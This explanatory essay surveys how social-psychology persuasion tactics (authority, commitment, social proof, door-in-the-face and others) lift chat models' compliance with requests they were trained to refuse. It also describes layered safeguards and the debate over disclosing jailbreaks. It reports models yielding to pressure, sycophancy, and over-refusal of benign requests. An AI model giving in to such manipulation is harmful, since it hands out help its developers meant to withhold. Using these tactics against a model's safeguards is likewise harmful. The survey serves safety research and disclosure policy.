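# Persuading Language Models Past Their Rules: Safety Risk, Research Probe, and What to Publish

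## What it means to persuade a chat model past its rules

Persuading a chat model past its rules means using ordinary social influence, in plain language, to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from enormous collections of human writing) that its developer has adapted for conversation. A user might claim authority, flatter the model, appeal to what everybody else does, or ask for a small harmless favour before the larger one, as salespeople do with customers. Some researchers treat the fact that these tactics sometimes work on chat models as a security flaw, and others treat it as a way to study how the models behave. The two views lead to different ideas about how much of a working method anyone should publish.

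### Why chat models refuse

Chat models need to refuse some requests because they learn hazardous knowledge in training. Developers train them on very broad collections of text to make them useful for many purposes, and some of that text teaches things that can do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that has learned from virology papers and may therefore be better at assisting with dangerous biology. Developers can filter out such material before training, which reduces some unwanted capabilities. But the datasets are huge, filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context.

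So developers face the situation that Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, describes at the start of his 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts. Their model has hazardous knowledge and can use it, but they want a product that does not help people do harm. They address this largely by getting the model to refuse harmful requests.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Much of it relies on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that rate well. Developers add adversarial training, in which they create prompts designed to make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. Refusal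 training also leaves most of the model's underlying knowledge in place. It changes how the model responds to a request, but the response can still depend on the wording.

For that reason developers combine refusal training with other safeguards. "Guardrails" here means everything a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and the main layers work at different moments. Refusal training acts inside the model as it answers. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers also monitor patterns of use, often after the conversation has ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company post about the model Claude Fable 5, describes this arrangement as "defense in depth", in which each mechanism is imperfect but the combination makes misuse very difficult.

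OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives more detail on how the layers connect. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies which threat category, if any, the answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can receive further automated review and, in some cases, human review, after which OpenAI may restrict or ban them. Vetted researchers can apply for access with fewer restrictions. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to miss the same cases.

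Stricter guardrails also block more harmless requests. A developer could stop nearly all persuasion by making its model refuse nearly everything, but nobody would want the product. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 for safe handling of severe requests, up from 0.943 for the model before it, while its score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

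The layers also matter when interpreting experiments. An experiment may test only the model, with no classifier. OpenAI runs its headline robustness tests this way and notes that they measure one layer. Even if someone persuades a model to answer, a classifier may cut the answer off, or the person may lose their account a week later. However, the two-stage system just described covers only two subject areas, so protection against other harmful requests depends more heavily on the model's own refusal.

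### Technical jailbreaks and ordinary talk

A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same but the prompt's surface form changes and the model's output shifts away from refusal. The paper therefore tests training on 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions, which pushes the model to give the disguised version the refusal it already gives the plain one.

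Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Attacks also differ in how they treat the model, and Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew a useful distinction in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. Much of the earlier work treated the model as an algorithm to break. Some of those attacks use computer-optimised text that looks like gibberish to people; others hide the request in an unusual encoding. A second group treats the model as a follower of instructions and gives it odd ones, such as acting out a fictional scene. Zeng and colleagues proposed treating the model as a partner in human communication. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and neighbouring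 fields, grouped them into 13 strategies, and tested whether requests that used them got past refusals. The three approaches overlap, since a user who claims to be an expert is both playing a role and invoking authority, but later classifications have kept persuasion as a category. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists it as a separate family and explains it by the training data, since models that learn from human dialogue also pick up patterns of social influence.

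The difference between technical and conversational methods matters first because it affects who can use them. An optimisation attack needs code and some knowledge of machine learning, while persuasion needs neither. Zeng and colleagues point out that even two-year-olds try persuasion on their families, and that users may do it to a chat model unintentionally. Lennart Meincke, who led a set of persuasion experiments at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that "people may not need to be computer security experts" to get bad behaviour out of a model.

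People who try to persuade a model will not necessarily succeed, though. Zeng and colleagues reported success rates above 92%, but they used an automated system to generate the persuasive wording, allowed ten attempts per request, and tested models that are now several generations old. The figure shows that persuasive language could defeat those models' refusals, not how often a member of the public would manage it by typing.

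Persuasion also looks like normal conversation. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested open-source models in several Indian languages, using prompts that imitate realistic human influence and avoid overtly malicious wording. It still found the models vulnerable, to a degree that varied with the language and the style of appeal. A filter that looks for gibberish will not catch such prompts. Developers cannot simply block the social cues either, because honest users also thank the model, mention deadlines and say what they do for a living. Sometimes a cue should change the answer, as when a user asking about drug doses says they are a nurse, but the model usually cannot check whether it is true. OpenAI's access programmes for vetted researchers verify people outside the conversation, which is workable for a laboratory but much less so for the general public.

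### A weakness, or an instrument

On the security view, a reliable way of talking a model past its refusals is a defect in a product that a very large number of people use, so it matters who learns about it and in what order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak publicly, because bad actors could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer fixes the problem. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and are campaigning for better ways to do so. People who hold this view want to know whether the method works on the full product with all its safeguards switched on, and whether the answers would help someone who meant harm.

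The other view treats persuasion as an experiment. A researcher writes two prompts that make the same request and match in length and tone, but only one contains a social cue, such as an appeal to authority. If the model complies more often with the cue than without it, the cue has had an effect, and the researcher has learned something about what the model absorbed from human text. Refusals are convenient to measure because models usually refuse some of the time without the cue, but not always, so a change shows up clearly. The harmful request is almost incidental to someone who holds this view, who wants a clean comparison and would prefer to have no classifier interfering with it.

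In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) report that persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% over 126,000 conversations. They treat this result primarily as a safety risk, but also as a research probe. They call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical" and stress that a malicious user needs no special expertise. They also call the models "parahuman", meaning that their behaviour resembles human responses without human experience behind it, and argue that social psychologists should help to map this behaviour. They suggest that good-faith users might get better work out of a model by treating it as a considerate manager treats a colleague.

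The two views differ over who should have the materials, not over the facts. A psychologist who wants to repeat the study needs the exact prompts, since a small change of wording can change the result, while a security team wants as few people as possible to have them. Such material is usually called dual-use, meaning it is useful both for protecting a system and for attacking it. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for weaknesses, which helps defenders find what to repair but can also be the first step of an attack. Persuasive prompts are also dual-use, because a developer can train a model to resist them and someone else can paste them into a chat window to get past its rules.

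Rando proposes a test that applies on either view: a jailbreak paper is worth publishing if it uncovers a new kind of vulnerability or breaks a defence whose makers claimed it was robust. Researchers learn very little from a paper that varies a known trick for a slightly higher success rate, and he advises them to avoid new jailbreak work unless they have a very good reason for it. He reports colleagues' objection that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. He largely accepts this, but would still rather see that effort go to more promising problems. By his standard, the first demonstrations that persuasion works had a stronger claim to publication than another variation on them would have.

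### What a finder can do

The most open way to report a working jailbreak is to publish all the prompts, results and model answers. Other researchers can then check the finding, and every developer learns of it at once, including small ones that nobody would have thought to contact, but so does everyone else. In Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, a technique that is already public counts as more serious than one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

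Someone who finds a jailbreak can instead publish the finding and withhold the prompts. Zeng and colleagues did roughly this. They told Meta and OpenAI before publication and publicly released only their taxonomy of techniques, and researchers have to apply for the jailbreak data. Independent checking then becomes slower and requires approval. With persuasion, it is also unclear how much withholding the prompts protects, because the principles behind them are in social psychology textbooks.

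Reporting a jailbreak only to the developer lets the developer fix it, provided it accepts the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no public channel for reporting flaws. Among policies that dealt with AI flaws, the acceptance rate was 27% for jailbreaks, 71% for prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into a system's input) and 90% for attempts to copy a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. A finder who reports a flaw may therefore never be free to publish it, and may not be clearly free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires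 no such agreement and allows publication once the finder has agreed the timing with the company.

A finder can also report a bypass to a government. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of specialists who work with the companies to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. A government can also act on a report in ways the finder did not plan, as in June 2026, when the United States put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a reported bypass.

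Finally, the finder can publish nothing and tell nobody. This spreads no new information, but it leaves the weakness in place for the next person who tries the same thing, which might happen sooner with persuasion than with an elaborate technical attack.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and allows time for a fix before publishing. In software the wait has typically been a few months, and since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center has taken in reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute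 said that bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses could help as vulnerability disclosure does for ordinary software.

This assumes that the developer can produce a fix before the waiting period ends, and experts disagree about that. Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a handful of examples. On persuasion in particular, Knowledge at Wharton reports that newer models appear harder to persuade than older ones, but Meincke told the magazine that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely.

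## The Wharton persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026

The rise in compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% comes from the second of two studies by Generative AI Labs, a research group at Wharton. According to GeekWire, the work began with Dan Shapiro, who runs a 3D-printer company in Seattle, trying principles of social psychology in his own conversations with ChatGPT. He then joined the group. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* supplied the principles, co-wrote both papers.

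Cialdini lists seven principles of persuasion. People are more likely to say yes to an expert (authority), to a request that fits something they have already agreed to (commitment), and to someone who praises them (liking) or has done them a favour (reciprocity). The same is true when time or supply is short (scarcity), when they hear that others do the same (social proof), and when the person asking belongs to their group (unity).

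### The preliminary study

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on two requests it often refused. One asked the model to insult the user, which harms nobody. The other asked how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that the researchers called a restricted drug. But lidocaine is legal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) pointed out in Fortune's *Researchers used persuasion techniques to manipulate ChatGPT into breaking its own rules*.

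For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control prompt without the social cue. They ran every combination of two requests, seven principles and two prompt types 1,000 times, or 28,000 conversations in total. The compliance rate (the share of conversations in which the model gave what it was meant to refuse) was 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. It rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug. The lift (the persuasive rate minus the control rate) was almost the same for both requests, at 39 and 38 percentage points.

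The results behind those averages varied widely. On the drug request, authority raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%, while social proof raised it only from 1.0% to 17.5%. Liking made no difference, because the model already complied with its control prompt 99.9% of the time. The researchers then tried three other insults and two other drugs in 70,000 further conversations, and the average increase was 28 points. Commitment again had the most reliable effect, but the ranking of the other principles varied by request. Meincke and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof", which seems about right for one small model and a handful of requests.

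### The 2026 study

The larger study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that the study was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans before they collected the data. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and come from their companies' smaller, cheaper lines.

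This time every request asked for help making a regulated substance. Meincke and colleagues started from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated precursor chemicals, sorted the substances by type, and tested every candidate in a pilot without persuasion. They considered only substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and chose one from each of six categories: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor.

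Three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types make 252 combinations. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination, or 126,000 in total. Each principle therefore has 18,000 conversations, half with the persuasive prompt and half with its control.

Newer models often hedge where older ones would have refused or complied, so the researchers graded answers on three levels. "No compliance" meant a refusal. "Partial compliance" meant the model named materials but held back essential details, and "full compliance" meant it gave a substantive procedure with specifics. Another language model did the grading.

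| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

All seven lifts were statistically significant. Across the 21 combinations of model and principle, the lift was positive in all 21 and significant in 19. Baseline compliance differed widely by substance, with the precursor highest and the opioid and the stimulant lowest, but persuasion raised compliance above those baselines. The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effect of each one depended heavily on its wording.

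### How large the effect is

Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reported that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the pooled figures, they rose by a factor of about 1.9, from 0.55 (0.353 / 0.647) with the control prompts to 1.05 (0.513 / 0.487) with persuasion. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between substances can give a somewhat higher figure, so the magazine's phrase may not be an error. But many readers will take "odds" to mean "chances", and the chance of compliance rose by a factor of only 1.45, from roughly one in three to one in two.

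The average lift across the seven principles in the table was just under 16 points, but it falls to about 12 without commitment. The median lift was 10 points, for authority. The magazine also highlighted a rise in compliance from 6% to 66%, but that result came from one model and one substance under the unity principle, whose average lift was 22 points.

The number of conversations makes these results look more precise than they are. With 63,000 conversations on each side of the comparison, chance variation in the overall lift is only about half a point either way. But the researchers wrote one pair of prompts per principle and ran it thousands of times, which gives a very good estimate for that pair but little evidence of how another wording of the same principle would do. Treating the seven pairs as the sample gives a rough 95% interval for the average lift of about 6 to 26 points, which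 is still clearly above zero but much wider. Jordan took a similar approach in a later experiment on refusals, basing the margins of error on the number of different requests rather than the number of repeated runs.

The count of 19 out of 21 needs the same caution. Each combination of model and principle was tested in 6,000 conversations, so even a difference of two or three points can be statistically significant. All three models also received the same seven pairs of prompts, so the 21 tests are not independent. The count does show that the direction of the effect was consistent across three companies' models.

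The prompts were also not a random sample of persuasive messages. Meincke and Shapiro told PsyPost, in Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that when newer models detect a persuasion tactic they "rebel against it" and compliance rates plummet, so the team had to make some of its cues less obvious. Clumsier prompts built on the same seven principles might have produced a smaller increase in compliance, or even a decrease. The team, one of whose members wrote the standard book on influence, obtained the 16-point increase after some development work. Preregistration guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the prompts typical of what ordinary users would write.

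### How well the control prompts match

The size of a lift depends on the control prompt used for comparison. The researchers matched their controls on length, tone and context, which is better than comparing a long persuasive message with a bare question. But some of the 2025 controls contained cues that could have pushed the model towards refusing. The control for authority cited someone with no relevant expertise, and the one for social proof said that few other models had complied. If these cues did discourage compliance, the lift is the difference in compliance between an encouraging cue and a discouraging one, which may be larger than the effect of adding an encouraging cue to a neutral request.

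Compliance also varied widely between control prompts. In 2025, GPT-4o mini complied with the same drug request 0.7% of the time with one control prompt and 99.9% of the time with another. Wording that the researchers did not intend as persuasion could therefore affect compliance more than the persuasion they were testing.

In the 2026 experiment, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%. The models and substances were the same for every principle, so the difference comes from the wording of the controls. That 38-point difference is more than twice the average lift from persuasion. The control for commitment is especially useful because, in the example that Meincke and colleagues published, it is just the request, with no story or framing. Compliance with that control was 47%.

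The persuasive prompts averaged 51.3%, about 4 points more than the plain request. Four of the seven (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity) did worse than the plain request. Apparently the framing those prompts needed, such as a small scene or an introduction, made the models less likely to comply, and the persuasive cue made up for only part of that drop. The comparison is fair if the commitment control was equally plain for all models and substances, since every prompt was tested on the same models with the same six requests.

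The experiment is still sound for a psychologist, because the framing within each pair is nearly the same and one element differs, so the lift shows that the element had an effect. A security team, however, wants to know how much more a user would get by persuading the model than by just asking. For most of these principles the answer seems to be little or nothing, although for commitment, social proof and scarcity it was between 16 and 36 points.

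The persuasive version of the commitment test includes an earlier exchange in which the model has already answered a related, easier request, while the control has no earlier exchange. Any difference could come from consistency with the earlier answer, which is how the commitment principle is supposed to work, or from something simpler, such as the model continuing the pattern of the earlier exchange. Jordan also describes that earlier compliance as scripted, which would mean that the researchers supplied the first answer without testing whether the model would give it.

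A better control would include a harmless earlier exchange that didn't commit the model to anything. Jordan tried this with requests for a negative opinion about some kind of institution, and found that asking a harmless factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models tested, by about 18 points on average. If chemistry requests behave the same way, the Wharton control understates the effect of commitment, but they may well behave differently, since the two kinds of request have little in common. Jordan also calculated that switching between the two baselines would have reversed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

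### Which requests the result covers

Choosing substances from the middle band was sensible for an experiment, as an earlier follow-up to the 2025 study had shown. In that follow-up, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, a larger model, in 49 combinations of seven requests and seven principles. GPT-4o complied every time in 12 of them, even without persuasion, and never complied in another 10, with or without it. The researchers set these 22 aside and reported that compliance in the remaining 27 rose from 23% to 33%. If the 22 are counted as showing no increase, the average increase over all 49 is about 6 percentage points.

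The 35.3% rate covers only six substances, which the researchers picked because the models were inconsistent about them, so it doesn't show how often these models help with drug requests in general. Substances that the models handled more consistently would have given a different baseline and probably a smaller increase from persuasion.

The selection also leaves out the requests that worry developers most. A model that refuses nearly every request for help with a biological weapon would fall below the band, and developers often add classifiers on those subjects as well. Persuasion might fail there, as it did in the ten combinations where GPT-4o never complied. But a low baseline doesn't guarantee resistance. In 2025, the commitment prompt raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the lidocaine request from 0.7% to 100%. Because the 2026 study has no data on the most dangerous requests, results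 for a benzodiazepine can't show whether persuasion would work on requests about a pathogen.

There is a narrower limit too, in that the researchers used only English prompts.

### What counted as compliance

The rates of 35.3% and 51.3% include partial answers. Dolan reports that the models complied "in some capacity" in those shares of conversations, and Jordan describes the Wharton outcome as "not refused". The 51.3% figure therefore does not mean that persuasion got a full procedure out of the models half the time. A reply that names some materials but withholds the details counts towards it, although such a reply may contain no more than an encyclopaedia entry.

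Whether this matters depends on how the results are used. For a researcher testing whether a social cue shifts a model away from refusing, a partial answer is a real shift, and discarding it would lose information. An assessment of harm needs separate figures for partial and full answers, because a partial answer omits the details a person would need to act on it.

The model's grading is reasonably good but not beyond doubt. Two people rated a random sample of 70 conversations, and Meincke and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.73 between their ratings and the model's, which they describe as strong (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). With so small a sample, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.8. The sample also included only one in every 1,800 conversations, so most of the 252 combinations had no human check. Still, this improves on 2025, when GPT-4o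 mini graded its own answers with a yes or a no and the researchers checked a smaller sample by hand.

Grading mistakes that affect both kinds of prompt equally would generally make the lift look smaller, so they cannot account for it. Unequal mistakes could. If persuasive prompts tend to produce longer and friendlier replies, and the grading model mistakes length for substance, some of the lift would be an artefact. Jordan's experiment suggests that this is worth checking. It used two grading models from companies other than the one under test, and on five of nine models the rate at which the graders disagreed varied with what had come earlier in the conversation. Jordan counted an answer as compliance only when both graders agreed.

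Nobody appears to have checked whether the chemistry was right. The 2026 grading scale measures how specific an answer is, and the 2025 grading model only classified answers by whether they explained how to make the drug. A confident but useless procedure would therefore score as full compliance on both. The sample answers in the 2025 preprint give conflicting descriptions of how to make lidocaine, so some of them are probably wrong. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the results on his blog, Schneier on Security, in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025), the first commenter asked whether the lidocaine formulations were real.

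The studies therefore measure whether a model stops refusing, not how much the resulting answer would help someone make a drug. Measuring that would require at least a chemist's review and a comparison with what a search engine or textbook already provides.

### Why the lift fell from about 40 points to 16

Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller lift in the later study partly to the earlier study's use of a small model that did no reasoning, and partly to its easier task, insulting the user. They are therefore cautious about concluding that models became less than half as easy to persuade within a year.

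The second part of that explanation does not fit their own data very well. In 2025 the lift for the drug request alone was 38 points, almost exactly the same as for the insult, so dropping the insult cannot account for the fall. The choice of drug might explain it, because a model may refuse more firmly when the law is stricter. Lidocaine is a legal anaesthetic, while the 2026 substances came from the federal schedules and the precursor list. The researchers also rewrote the prompts, selected the substances by a different method and replaced yes-or-no grading with three levels. They made all these changes at once, and any of them could have affected the lift.

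The GPT-4o follow-up gives a cleaner comparison because it kept the 2025 prompts and requests and changed only the model. Across the same seven requests, the average lift was about 31 points for GPT-4o mini and about 6 for GPT-4o. The tested versions date from July and August 2024, so two models that the same company released within weeks of each other differed by more than the two studies did. The gap between 40 and 16 could therefore reflect which models the researchers happened to choose as much as any general progress. Measuring progress would require running one fixed set of prompts and requests on older and newer models from the same line.

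### A later test on the same models

Meincke and colleagues conclude that persuasion principles affect "LLMs as a class". Jordan's study is directly relevant because it included the same three models among its nine and tried door-in-the-face, a classic technique that the Wharton team had left out. A person using this technique asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment with people, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%.

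The technique lowered compliance by 16 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 compared with asking directly, and made no significant difference on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Among larger models given identical requests, it raised compliance by 36.5 points on Anthropic's Opus 5 and lowered it by 23 points on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan repeated the test with requests that models had refused in public benchmarks. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and compliance did not rise significantly on any model.

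This does not contradict the Wharton result, because Jordan's main requests were for opinions rather than chemistry, and the failure of one technique does not undermine the findings on the seven others. It does count against the broader inference that whatever works on people will work on language models in general. Seven principles moved three models in the expected direction after the researchers had adapted the prompts, but the next technique tried moved different models in different directions. Jordan concludes that a technique's rank depends on how the experimenter implements it and which models are in the test.

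### What the researchers released

The 2025 preprint gives enough detail for another researcher to rerun the main experiment from the document alone. Meincke and colleagues printed a complete pair of prompts for every principle and for both requests, along with sample answers from the model, including full-length answers to the drug request. They also printed the instructions for the grading model, the compliance rate for each combination and the full regression tables, but not the 28,000 transcripts. On the web page that accompanied the preprint, they showed only the insult prompts.

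In 2026 the researchers published one example pair per principle on the group's website, all from one model and one substance, next to the average rates. They mostly cut the model's compliant answers to a short description. This withholds much of the chemistry, which is sensible because the substances are now controlled ones. But the persuasive wording, which is the method, remains visible, and it would be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse the study than a sample answer of uncertain accuracy.

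Neither the preprint nor the two web pages mention notifying OpenAI, Anthropic or Google before publication, though the researchers may have contacted the companies privately. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about the first study.

On the 2025 page, Meincke and colleagues accepted that bad actors could misuse the techniques, but wrote that "the primary significance" lay in what the results revealed about AI systems. That view helps explain their openness, since it gives a reason to share the prompts with other psychologists. By 2026 the same group was putting the safety risk first, but it still published example prompts.

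## Whether the experiments reveal a model's psychology

Meincke and colleagues justify their experiments partly as a way to learn about the models. How much the experiments show depends on why the persuasive prompts worked, and the rise in compliance has several possible explanations.

The experiments belong to machine psychology, in which researchers give language models the behavioural tests that psychologists designed for people. One large advantage over testing people is that a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times in fresh conversations, whereas a person would remember the earlier attempts. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, contrast behavioural work with mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings. The weakness of behavioural tests is that a model can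 act as a person would for reasons that no person would have. Jordan, reviewing the field, notes that only some regularities in human behaviour carry over to models, so researchers have to check each one.

### The parahuman account

Meincke and colleagues described their first results as "parahuman" in July 2025. In their 2026 explanation, models learn to associate social cues with compliance from text in which people defer to experts, return favours, keep to commitments and go easier on members of their own group. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which also trains the model to bend to social pressure. Persuasion still works when a model reasons before answering, which the researchers take as a sign that the susceptibility lies in absorbed patterns and not in the model's explicit reasoning. They call this the most plausible account, but also write that "we don't know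 exactly why" persuasion works.

The Wharton experiments used only finished models, so they could not test the first two steps. Other researchers have studied earlier stages, using open models whose developers release checkpoints (copies saved during training). Most of this work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, which is related to but different from giving in to persuasion.

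*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints. Some are base models, which have learned from text but have not been trained as assistants, and the rest come from after assistant training. The paper separates how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model already held its answer. Assistant training changed the firmness far more than the movement. This supports the first step, since it suggests that much of the response to a user's claim is present before assistant training. But base models have had no refusal training, so persuasion has little to overcome, and researchers cannot run the Wharton test on them in the same form.

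A larger project, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), tracks yielding across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. It cites a finding that models gave up correct answers under a bare challenge after the later training, but rarely before it. Different kinds of yielding may therefore come from different stages of training.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on human feedback makes models more sycophantic. According to *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answers human raters preferred, and that training on those preferences can increase several forms of sycophancy. Another team compared three families of open models before and after assistant training and found no clear effect. Such comparisons are difficult because base models often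 produce unusable text. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at each stage of three open training pipelines, filtering left only 15% to 48% of the base models' responses but over 90% for most of the later checkpoints. Comparisons between stages therefore partly reflect differences in which answers were kept.

A comparison with people also supports the second step. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study in which 11 models protected the user's self-image, on average, 45 percentage points more than people did. A model that had only copied human text should be about as accommodating as people. The excess suggests that something else in training, quite possibly the raters' preferences, made the models more accommodating.

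All three models in the 2026 study had reasoning switched on throughout, so the study shows that persuasion can work on reasoning models. Testing whether reasoning makes a difference would require running the same model with it on and off. In another study, of 17 models, training for reasoning strengthened resistance to sustained pressure. Meincke and colleagues report that models sometimes noticed the tactic while reasoning, as in "The user is trying to butter me up". But that remark comes from the test of flattery, which raised compliance by only 7 points, and in the researchers' own experience, detected tactics backfire. To show that persuasion still works after a model detects it, they would need the compliance rate for only the conversations in which the model noticed the tactic.

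### Evidence about who is asking

A stated identity or purpose can be a good reason to answer differently. A pharmacist is more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate question about a controlled drug, and a model that takes this into account may be estimating who is asking. If so, strong credentials should affect its answers more than weak ones, and cues irrelevant to the request, such as compliments, should have no effect, whereas under the parahuman account irrelevant cues should also work.

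Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time, whichever group it was attributed to. When the group had nine members, the models followed wrong answers from experts 36.5% of the time on reading comprehension, and wrong answers from other models 16.0% of the time. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

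Bajaj and Tiganj interpret this as a learned heuristic that treats expertise as strong evidence, possibly combined with a learned tendency to defer to it. The heuristic is reasonable, because each prompt contained only one question and the model had no way to detect that these experts were unreliable. The result fits the evidence explanation at least as well as the parahuman one. Friends had little influence, which is also slightly hard to reconcile with the parahuman explanation.

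Meincke and Shapiro described a similar contrast to Dolan, saying that a model is more likely to do something if people support it in a survey, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This too fits both explanations, since human opinion is better evidence than AI opinion of what people find acceptable.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that the evidence explanation does not predict. The researchers asked six models to vote on which of two fruits a group should display in a room, gave each model a private preference, and told it that other participants preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models went along with the others more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous, even though making the vote public gives no information about the fruit. A fifth did so once the researchers added that the vote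 would affect its later evaluation, or that it would keep working with the same group.

However, models don't always respond to social pressure in a graded, humanlike way. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, with no consistent difference between a norm from a casual remark and one from an executive order. Someone weighing the evidence would have treated the two differently, and presumably most employees would too.

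The increases in compliance in the Wharton study are also ambiguous evidence about a model's psychology. Praise and a small favour give the model the least information about the person asking, and they had the smallest effects. But both still increased compliance, by amounts that depended on the wording.

### Playing a part

In the fruit experiment, the researchers gave the model a name and a seat in an imaginary meeting, which weakens the result as evidence of psychology. Models have learned from many accounts of meetings in which people give in when their colleagues are watching. A model could produce the same vote by predicting what a character in that meeting would do.

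The same problem affects some of the Wharton prompts. In the published examples for authority and unity, the social cue belongs to a character in a short imagined scene. The control uses the same scene, so the fiction alone cannot explain the increase in compliance. But a helpful answer may be more plausible within the story when the character would trust the person asking. The examples for commitment and reciprocity have no such scene, and commitment produced the largest increase, so role play cannot be the whole explanation.

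An experimenter could separate the two by placing the same cue inside a scene in one condition and presenting it as a fact about the real user in the other. If the cue raised compliance only inside the scene, the model was probably continuing a story. Jordan's door-in-the-face study allows a rough version of this comparison. Zeng and colleagues had earlier written that technique into a single message, with no actual refusal, and it ranked near the bottom of their 40 techniques. Jordan had the models actually refuse a large request first, and compliance with the smaller one rose by 14 to 37 points on four of Anthropic's models. The technique apparently worked better acted out than written into one message, the opposite of what we would expect if the models were only continuing a story, although the two studies also used different models and requests.

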